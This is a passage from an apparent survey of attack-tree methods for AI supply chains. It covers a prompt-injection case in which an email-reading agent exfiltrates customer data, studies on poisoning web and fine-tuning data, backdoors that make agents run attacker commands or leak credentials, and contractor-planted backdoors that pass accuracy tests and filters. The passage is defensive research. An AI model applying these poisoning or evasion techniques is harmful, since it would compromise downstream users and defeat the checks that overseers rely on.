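*Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version with 117 vectors from 370 sources and an online tool for browsing them. It relies on the same surveys, which the researchers ran before adding the ten extra vectors.

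The 2023 paper also gives a reason to doubt that any tree based on past attacks is complete. The first attack its authors found that used a misleading package name took place in 2017, and the only earlier discussion of the idea they found was a 2016 master's thesis. They now consider such names probably the most exploited vector. A tree compiled in 2015 from published attacks would have lacked that branch. Trees for AI supply chains that rely on known incidents have the same weakness.

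### What OR-only trees lose

Ladisa and colleagues use only OR nodes because a taxonomy has to put each case in exactly one class, so the children of every node must be alternatives. This works fairly well for malicious packages, because once a victim installs one, its code can run and the attacker may need nothing more. But one branch contains a hidden AND, because an attacker who creates a new malicious package also has to advertise it, or nobody will install it. The tree combines both steps in a single node.

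Hidden ANDs matter more for a learned backdoor, which does nothing until someone supplies the trigger. If an analyst changed every AND in the assistant's tree from the previous section to an OR, the cost of the cheapest attack would fall from 40 to 5, because getting the trigger phrase into the assistant's input would alone count as success. The total probability would rise from 0.158 to 0.943.

An analyst could avoid this by making each leaf a complete attack, such as "poison the fine-tuning data, get it past the checks and deliver the trigger". The tree would then be correct, with three leaves, one for each minimal attack. But it would no longer show that all three attacks need the trigger, which is the most useful thing a defender can learn from the original tree.

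Ladisa and colleagues write that attackers need only a single weakness, while defenders have to cover the whole attack surface. This is true of any tree with only OR nodes. In a tree with AND nodes, a defender can sometimes block many routes by protecting one step. An OR-only tree also cannot represent a safeguard such as separate approval of releases, which adds an AND node.

The one-class rule is still useful for counting incidents, because a researcher who wants to know how often attackers take over maintainers' accounts needs each incident to appear only once. But the experts' placements differed from the tree's in a quarter of cases, even at the top level, so the classes are less clear-cut than the rule requires.

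### What the tree loses by leaving out insiders

Ladisa and colleagues also exclude insiders, meaning maintainers of the project under attack and people who work for outside services that help develop, build or distribute it. In the assistant's tree, this would remove much of the contractor branch. It would rule out a contractor who deliberately corrupts the training, as well as employees of a data supplier or model hub. An outsider who breaks into the contractor's systems would still count. So would a stranger who publishes a backdoored model, since that corresponds to creating a new malicious package.

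The 2023 version adds "protestware", software that a maintainer sabotages to make a political point. This complicates the exclusion of insiders, because such a maintainer is an insider in the ordinary sense. The paper still assumes that attackers start with access only to public information and resources.

Leaving out insiders matters less for open-source software, where users can at least inspect the source code that an insider changed. The experts gave reviewing proposed code changes their highest average rating for usefulness, 4.6 out of 5, but a firm can't review a model's weights this way.

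Other safeguards carry over to models to different degrees. The experts considered version pinning useful and low-cost. It also stops anyone from swapping a model later, but it does not help if the model had a backdoor from the start. Building packages from source would block two of the three ways to subvert a legitimate package, yet the experts gave it the worst ratio of usefulness to cost of all 33 safeguards. One expert pointed out that it helps only if someone reviews the code. The equivalent for a pretrained model would be to check the training data and repeat the pretraining, but the dataset is far too large for anyone to read and few organisations can afford the pretraining.

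### Scoring a path through a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and calls outside tools such as translators. A program called the orchestrator plans tasks and passes information between the tools and the model. The tree for interfering with medical care has five branches: prompt injection (feeding the model malicious instructions), poor handling of user sessions, manipulation of the orchestrator, model tampering and interception of web traffic. Attack paths are generally sequential ANDs, in which the attacker first gains a foothold and then carries out the attack.

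The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published vulnerability that resembles the step and reuse its ratings. They calculate exploitability, which is higher when the attack is easier:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user action
```

The four factors reflect whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a legitimate user has to act. The maximum result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, when every factor is at its easiest setting.

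In the prompt-injection branch, the attacker first needs control of something that feeds the model's input. There are five alternatives:

| Foothold | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Already be an authorised user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal a session key or API key | 2.07 |

An OR node takes the maximum, so the foothold scores 3.89. The attacker then injects the instructions, either directly or through a tool or knowledge base, and both options also score 3.89. AND nodes, including sequential ones, take the minimum, which is again 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the severity of the harm only at the root. They assume serious damage to the integrity of medical advice and none to confidentiality or availability, which gives 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total of 7.49 rounds up to 7.5 out of 10, or "High".

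Using maximum and minimum prevents shared nodes from distorting the result. But the rule for AND nodes counts only the hardest step, so an attack that needs ten steps with a score of 3.89 each gets the same score as an attack that needs one such step. This makes the rule poorly suited to supply-chain attacks, where much of the difficulty can lie in the number of steps that must succeed.

Using the minimum also affects how defences score. Strengthening all five footholds reduces the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Also requiring a person to approve high-impact medical actions leaves it at 1.62, because the footholds are already the hardest part. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this as a way to avoid redundant protection, but note that human approval still makes the system safer. Multiplying probabilities instead would show a further reduction from the approval step.

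### Why so many paths score 7.5

Thirteen of the 15 branches across the three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this mainly to their choice to model simple network attacks that need neither special access nor help from a user, and to give each goal one serious type of harm. The standard's coarse weights and rounding then give quite different attacks the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi also score the system before adding any defences. They recommend using the scores to compare defences and the tree to see where each weakness lies.

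This explanation is reasonable, but the OR rule also contributes. A path reaches the maximum exploitability if each stage has at least one alternative at the maximum, which becomes more likely as the analyst lists more alternatives.

Another of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules can lower a path's score when the attacker gains options. They treat the injection step as complicated if at least half of the possible footholds are complicated, which reduces its exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22. Only one of the current five footholds is complicated. If an analyst added three more complicated ones, half of the eight would be complicated, and the path's overall score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9. They call their treatment of ties "conservative", but here it lowers the estimated risk.

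*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, ranks the threats differently. It gives prompt injection a likelihood of 4 out of 5. Model tampering gets a 2 if the attacker has to break into the infrastructure and a 3 if the attacker is an engineer who already has permission to fine-tune the model. In the CVSS version, both branches score 7.5. The companion paper's ratings rely on judgement, but they preserve a difference that seems real and that the more formal method loses.

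### Where the supply chain enters the healthcare trees

Model tampering is the branch closest to an AI supply-chain attack. It covers poisoning the model, replacing it and extracting information from it. For any of these, the attacker must first gain access to the model's weights, architecture or intermediate outputs, for example through badly configured storage. The tree also requires that nobody verifies the model's integrity, so that an attacker can alter or replace the files unnoticed. Poisoning has further conditions on the training pipeline, retraining schedule and data filtering.

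These conditions describe someone who interferes with a model or pipeline the healthcare provider already has. If the provider instead downloads a model whose publisher put a backdoor in it, the publisher needs no access to the provider's storage, and the file will pass an integrity check. An analyst would have to add something like the pretrained-model branch of the assistant's tree to cover this case.

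Outside suppliers appear elsewhere in the trees. An attacker can feed instructions to the model by tampering with the translator, poisoning a knowledge base or compromising a plugin. But these attacks reach the assistant while it is running and do not change what the model learned before the provider received it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also exclude effects that cross from one security domain to another, and they keep the CVSS Scope setting at "Unchanged" throughout. Scope records whether a flaw in a component under one authority harms components under another. An upstream developer's poisoned model that harms a hospital would arguably require "Changed" instead. Under the CVSS formula, that setting would raise the prompt-injection path's score from 7.5 to 8.6. The higher score would still describe harm to one victim, and it would be the same whether the model had one user or ten thousand.

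Nagaraja and Bahsi do not count logging, alerts or later audits as lowering exploitability, because these measures do not make a single successful attack harder. They recognise that such measures reduce risk and discuss them separately. But a firm that used only their exploitability scores would see no benefit from keeping records of where its models came from, even if those records let it find and withdraw a corrupted model within hours.

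### Trees that start from the harm

MATRA also starts from harm to the organisation. The root of each tree names an asset and what happens to it. The attacker must achieve every objective below the root, but can use any of the alternative methods listed under each one. Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihood as low, moderate or high, taking the highest rating among the methods for each objective and then the lowest across objectives.

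In the case study, a developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to help run an online booking business. The agent reads customers' emails and can query the customer database. A malicious customer could hide instructions in an email attachment to make the agent send out other customers' data. The attacker would have to both manipulate the agent and get the data out.

With the default settings, the risk is 9, the highest possible. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access leaves it at 9, because the agent can still email the data or put it in the address of an image that the developer's messaging app loads automatically. Restricting whom the agent can email and removing encoded data from its links lower the risk to 3. Manipulating the agent is as easy as before, since it has to read customers' emails to do its job, but the AND node also requires the attacker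 to get the data out, which is no longer easy.

The framework's list of possible threat sources includes suppliers, but the case study covers only a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. A backdoored model would fit into the trees with little redrawing, as another way to manipulate the agent. The same restrictions on outgoing data would help, because they limit what the agent can send regardless of why it misbehaves. This may be the trees' most useful lesson for a firm that can't check where its model came from.

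MATRA also includes trees with no attacker, which makes it similar to the fault trees from which attack trees were derived. In one example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent cancels the paid ones as well. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their trees can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues used to build them. They also warn that taking the minimum and maximum may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact, and that systems of several agents may need extra modelling to show how an attack spreads between them.

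*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) models attacks on machine-learning systems according to whether they violate confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. It evaluates the risk at each node to determine the overall risk of an attack, and supports its analysis with a review of academic papers. Classifying by harm can split a single supply-chain attack across several trees. In the healthcare case, model tampering appears under both interference with medical care and loss of access, although one corrupted model could cause both. An analyst who added up the trees' risks would count the same corruption twice.

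### A tree for tampering with training data

*STRIDE-AI*, by Mauri and Damiani, adapts STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types, to machine learning. They start with the assets in the machine-learning pipeline and the security properties each should have, then look for threats to those properties. A set of slides called *STRIDE AI* contains a small attack tree for one such threat, tampering with a stream of training data between two systems. The tree has both OR and AND gates, and its leaves include an unauthenticated connection and stolen login credentials.

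This tree concerns training data, but these steps target the link between two systems. An attacker who edits a web page before a crawler copies it doesn't need an open connection or a stolen password, and even a secure link will then carry the altered data. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), drawing on an earlier survey, notes that attackers can falsify data at the source as well as in storage. A tree for an AI supply chain would need branches for both, because encryption and passwords protect the data only after someone has collected it.

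### Whether people can use attack trees

Ladisa and colleagues' survey of 134 developers offers some evidence that people find attack trees understandable. Assessing the tree was optional, and 53 developers chose to do it. Of these, 41 found it understandable and 46 considered it useful for raising awareness. Those who volunteered were probably more interested than most, so these proportions may be too high for developers in general. The survey also found that, for all but one of the main types of attack, most of the 134 developers did not know whether they had any protection.

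Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied the acceptability of attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with defence nodes, and concluded that a limited technical background is sufficient. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite this study as evidence that such trees can help people without much technical knowledge reason about risk. This is encouraging for AI supply chains, where lawyers and purchasing staff may have to discuss the same threats as engineers. However, people can find a diagram acceptable and still misread it.

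Attack trees are harder to draw correctly than to read. Nagaraja and Bahsi's two papers give the same three conditions for poisoning the healthcare model: access to the training data or pipeline, a plan to retrain the model, and weak filtering of the data. The companion paper says all three are necessary and joins them with AND, but the CVSS paper joins them with "or". If a hospital never retrains its model, the AND version rules out this kind of poisoning, while the OR version leaves the hospital exposed whenever its data filtering is weak. AND is almost certainly right, since poisoned data can't affect a model that nobody trains on it. The companion paper leaves validation by healthcare and security experts to future work. A reviewer could catch such a mistake by checking each gate against a case like this hospital.

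## Poisoned training and fine-tuning data

The data branch of the assistant's tree has two leaves so far: the attacker gets altered examples into a source the firm uses, then gets them past the firm's checks. Poisoning experiments show that the model must also train on enough of these examples, and that the attacker needs a way to use the result.

```
Corrupt a model through its training data  (AND)
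    1. Get malicious records into the dataset  (OR)
        1.1 Through web content that a crawler copies
        1.2 Through a dataset the developer buys or downloads
        1.3 Through an annotator who writes or labels examples
        1.4 Through user feedback that becomes training data
    2. Have the records survive filtering
    3. Have the model train on enough of them
    4. Exploit the effect later  (AND)
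        4.1 The effect survives any further training
        4.2 The trigger reaches the finished model
```

Leaf 4.2 applies only to backdoors. An attacker who wants a model to praise one brand needs no trigger, because ordinary users ask about brands anyway. Leaf 4.2 is the same step as leaf r in the assistant's tree, so an analyst who inserts this subtree there should treat the two as one shared node.

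### Entry through the web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do so.

The first affects image datasets such as LAION-400M. Its makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy, a model trained on that copy misclassified their chosen image in 60% of trials.

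The second attack affects Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot captures the article stays in that snapshot. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, although editing limits and bans would reduce this in practice.

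Node 1 is an OR because either method alone would get records into a dataset. The expired domains fit under both 1.1 and 1.2, since the developer downloads a dataset whose contents are still on the web. This overlap is harmless in an OR node as long as the analyst counts the route once.

In response, dataset maintainers added hashes of the original images to six datasets, and the most popular download tool now has an option to check them. The researchers also told Wikipedia about the snapshot problem and suggested randomising the order of articles or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors review it. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforces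 the check loses more than half of the images still online, even though many of the changes are harmless, such as resizing.

In 2023 the researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. Deliberate poison has since turned up in web data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Some of these tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. They found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much pretraining text, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. The people behind these tools want to spoil training in general, not plant a backdoor. One page will not corrupt a model, but amateurs have achieved leaf 1.1.

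Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the chain from entry to dataset for comments on web pages. Three things have to happen, and the probabilities multiply as at any AND node:

```
The page has a comment section                     0.034
The comment appears in the text the crawler saves  0.719
The page survives filtering                        0.055
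All three                                          0.0013
```

About 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. That is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset. The researchers also did the calculation for online advertisements, but an attacker could not poison the dataset by buying adverts because the crawler does not save their text.

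### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that share, large models would be fairly safe from poisoning, because an attacker would have to plant a great deal of text to reach 0.1% of a huge dataset.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more data. They also trained two of the sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that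 taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a different model to switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

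This changes the cost of leaves such as d1 in the assistant's tree, getting altered examples into a source, which costs the attacker 15. Suppose the dataset grows tenfold and the cost of d1 is proportional to the number of altered examples. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the dataset, d1 would cost 150 and the whole data attack 175, so the pretrained-model attack, at 55, would become the cheapest. If the attacker needs a fixed number of examples, d1 stays at 15 and the data attack remains the cheapest, at 40. The data attack could also get cheaper, because a larger dataset draws on more sources and gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. A developer can't count on clean data to dilute the poison, because adding clean data can strengthen some kinds of poison.

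The tree also has a weakness when an attack needs a fixed number of documents. Node 1 is an OR, so it treats the four entry routes as alternatives, but an attacker can combine them. If the attack needs 250 documents, 150 could come from the web and 100 from a bought dataset, though neither batch would be enough alone. An analyst can add a fifth child, "through several routes together", but nothing in the tree shows that it is missing.

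Based on the 0.13% figure for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section and an attacker would skip them, leaving about 6,300 to try. In other respects, the estimate greatly understates the work. The researchers inserted their comments into archived copies of pages, where no moderator or spam filter could delete them. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that a short comment is as effective as a long document.

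The bigger doubt is whether 250 poisoned documents are enough to cause anything worse than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises this objection and adds that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs probably depends on what the backdoor is meant to do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then trained them as agents on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the earlier figure of 250, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of the test prompts that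 contained the trigger, even with 32 tries at each. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, it did so on 10.5%. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and every model in the study trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this behaviour. It does show that an analyst shouldn't list 250 documents as the requirement for every backdoor.

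### Why fine-tuning data is different

A fine-tuning dataset might hold ten thousand examples that someone chose or wrote for the purpose. No crawler collects them, so an attacker has to insert poisoned examples through a supplier, an annotator or the users.

Each of these routes is plausible, but researchers have measured them very little. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that training data offered as a way to raise benchmark scores can carry backdoors. Developers who want higher scores have a good reason to download such data. Suppliers also generate data with other models, and this data can pass on those models' traits. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the annotation contractors who write examples, but that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than how feasible it is to poison the web. The best-known case of poisoning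 through users is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of poisoning in practice.

The number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor varies in fine-tuning, as it does in pretraining. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments on an agent, in which the numbers of clean and poisoned examples were varied independently. The backdoor made the agent send the user's credentials to an attacker. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data, and it commonly did from about 1,000. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The share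 of poisoned examples did matter in one way, because when they outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

Getting a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes much less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. When 90 of those 4,500 (2%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

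| What the backdoor does | Stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Works at all four model sizes |
| Runs an attacker's command | Pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries each |
| Sends out credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Usually takes hold |
| Complies with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 90 | Over 90% success |

A small dataset gives the defender one advantage, which is that people can read it. If 250 of 10,000 examples are malicious, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one malicious example. In the training data for the pretraining study's 13-billion-parameter model, a reviewer who read 100 random documents would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, assuming documents averaged 1,000 tokens.

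A developer may see a malicious example without recognising it. One who does recognise it can remove everything else from the same source, provided there is a record of where each example came from. Cinà and colleagues recommend such audit trails, along with limits on who may change the training data. Both are much easier to arrange for a few dozen annotators than for the whole web.

### What filters catch

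How much a filter helps depends on whether it removes poisoned examples all together or one at a time. The earlier calculation, in which a 60% filter cut the chance of step d2 by 60%, is right if the filter removes either all of the examples or none, as when one discovery leads the firm to reject the whole source. If the filter removes examples one at a time, the attacker can compensate by submitting more. A filter that removes 60% then multiplies the number needed by 2.5, and one that removes 90% multiplies it by 10, from 250 to 2,500.

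The filters that developers apply to web data make the attacker do more work because they remove most documents, but they barely distinguish poisoned documents from others. In the study of comments, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their ordinary comments.

The result is worse for code. Zhang and colleagues found that 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. Yet 93.6% passed the public filtering process they tested, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's form but not its correctness.

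Filters for poisoned fine-tuning data have also done badly. One common method flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the theory that altered examples read oddly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* applied this method to three tasks, at a setting that wrongly discards fewer than 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two, so discarding 5% of the data at random would have done better. The model assigned higher probability to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. A filter that flagged unusually probable text might have caught many of them, but a defender would have to know to look for such text in advance, and an attacker could adapt.

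*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that detect unusual text and an AI judge that rated each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The best recent filtering result is for captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets, while three earlier filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. None of the studies above reports a comparable result for text.

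*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any poisoning that works leaves a statistical difference, and gives a reasonably fast test for it. The theorem guarantees only that the test does better than guessing, although it did well on two image datasets. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the source was once clean. A firm with an old, trusted copy of a dataset may be able to use the test, but Carlini and colleagues point out that no trusted copy exists for the web as a whole.

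### Whether the effect lasts

Node 4 is an AND because a backdoor must both survive later training and be triggered. The evidence on survival conflicts. In the experiment with 90 poisoned examples, further clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used a similar round of training, followed by reinforcement learning, and their backdoor survived both. The results may differ because the clean answers in the first experiment taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour the backdoor had undermined, while nothing in the second taught the agent not to run the attacker's command.

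The two pretraining studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues, who used poison to make models prefer one company to another, found that larger models lost more of the effect in later training. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million kept under 15%. One explanation would be that clean training can change a preference because it shows up in ordinary conversation, but may never include a backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested this directly.

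The choice of trigger matters even more. The 10.5% success rate above was for a rare string of characters that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The user's own request supplies such a path, so the attacker doesn't need to deliver the trigger. Defenders then can't stop the attack by keeping the trigger out, which is why Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run.

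### Measured values and judgement

| Leaf | Basis for a number |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Web content | Measured for comments; estimated from real data for expired domains and Wikipedia |
| 1.2 Bought or downloaded dataset | Judgement |
| 1.3 Annotators | Judgement |
| 1.4 User feedback | Judgement, with a few known incidents |
| 2 Filtering | Measured for particular filters and kinds of poison |
| 3 Quantity | Measured for a handful of behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
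| 4.1 Survival | Measured in small models, with conflicting results |
| 4.2 Trigger | Judgement, except that an everyday trigger needs no delivery |

An analyst cannot multiply the measured values together, because they come from different attacks. The 0.13% for comments comes from poison that favours a company, the 250 documents from a backdoor that produces gibberish, and the 92.7% from a dataset with about 500,000 poisoned documents. For annotators and bought data, even a rough probability would be a guess, so the simpler ratings described earlier suit those leaves better.

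## Training done by an outside contractor

In outsourced training, the customer supplies data and instructions, and a contractor, cloud platform or fine-tuning service trains the model without the customer seeing the process. Contractors often hand over the weights, but some services keep them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI's fine-tuning customers can use the resulting model only through an API. *Lethe* (2025) considers the threat most relevant to small organisations that need fine-tuning but can't afford the hardware.

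Someone who poisons data can only plant examples and hope that they reach the model. A trainer can add examples with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. The trainer can also remove the evidence afterwards. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes it after training, so that anyone who later inspects the dataset finds nothing wrong.

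These extra powers also affect how well a backdoor can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it just as easily, though getting them may be hard. Kaneko's proof does not cover a trainer who writes to the weights directly, which is how some provably undetectable backdoors are installed.

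### The contractor subtree

In the assistant's tree, the contractor route was a single leaf, c, with a cost of 60 and a probability of 0.05. It breaks down as follows:

```
Corrupt a model through outsourced training  (AND)
    1. Control the training run or its result  (OR)
        1.1 Be the contractor
        1.2 Bribe or coerce one of the contractor's employees
        1.3 Break into the contractor's systems
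    2. Create a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact
    3. Have the customer accept the model
    4. Get the trigger into something the finished model reads
```

Step 4 is the shared node r, so only steps 1 to 3 replace leaf c.

The leaves under node 1 suit different attackers. Leaf 1.1 has a cost of 0 for a dishonest contractor, who already controls the run, but anyone else would first have to set up a business and win the job. An analyst who gave the leaf a single cost of 0 and took the minimum would conclude that control is free for everyone. Calculating the tree separately for each kind of attacker is safer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that someone with access to a system can alter the model's parameters directly, so an intruder may not need to interfere with the training.

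Some attacks that use a fine-tuning service don't belong in this category. Souly and colleagues put a backdoor into GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, but they supplied the poisoned data themselves and the service trained on it as asked, so this is a data-poisoning attack. *Surgery* (2026) studies the reverse threat, in which a customer uploads harmful examples and the provider has to keep the resulting model safe.

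### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the founding study of this threat, describes two scenarios. In the first, a customer specifies a network's architecture, sends it out for training and accepts the result if it reaches a target accuracy on test data the trainer has never seen. In the second, the customer downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task.

The first experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. Gu and colleagues added copies of training images with the trigger and false labels, then retrained the network. In one version, they aimed to make the network read each digit with the trigger as the next digit up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for one without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's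 answer on more than 99% of images with the trigger. In some versions, the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked, which someone who controlled only the data could not have done.

The second experiment used a detector for American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

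On clean images, the backdoored detectors' average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained detector. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but only if they knew what an honestly trained detector would score.

For the second scenario, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored American sign detector and retrained only its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The first two rows below are for a separate attack, in which the trigger causes a random wrong answer.

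| Detector | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| American signs, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| American signs, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish signs, from an honest American detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish signs, from a backdoored one | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. It made the Swedish detector less accurate, whereas the original attack could make a detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. To strengthen it, Gu and colleagues found the neurons in the American network that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. The study's well-known drop of about 25 points comes from this version, which required editing weights by hand. The change also reduced accuracy on clean images, so strengthening the backdoor increased the risk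 that the model would be rejected.

### Backdoors in language models

The same method works on language models. In one backdoor from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. The backdoor works almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

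An attacker can corrupt more kinds of output in a language model. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes models that return harmless code to ordinary requests and malicious code when the trigger is present, although later training on clean data can weaken the backdoor. Backdoors can also affect tasks outside the poisoned training data. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), backdoors from a single poisoned dataset have carried over to more than ten such tasks.

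### Why an accuracy test barely helps

Customers usually test a model before accepting it, but their test inputs almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, a model that is 95% accurate would give about 500 wrong answers, and the backdoor would add only one more. Hu and colleagues tested their backdoored agents, which ran an attacker's command when triggered, on a benchmark of ordinary shell tasks. After post-training, none of the models produced the command on these tasks, and they performed as well as clean models.

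A dishonest contractor can also hold back some of the customer's data from training, use it to measure accuracy in much the same way as the customer will, and adjust the model until it passes. Gu and colleagues mention that the accuracy target may come from a service-level agreement, in which case the contractor knows exactly what score the model must reach.

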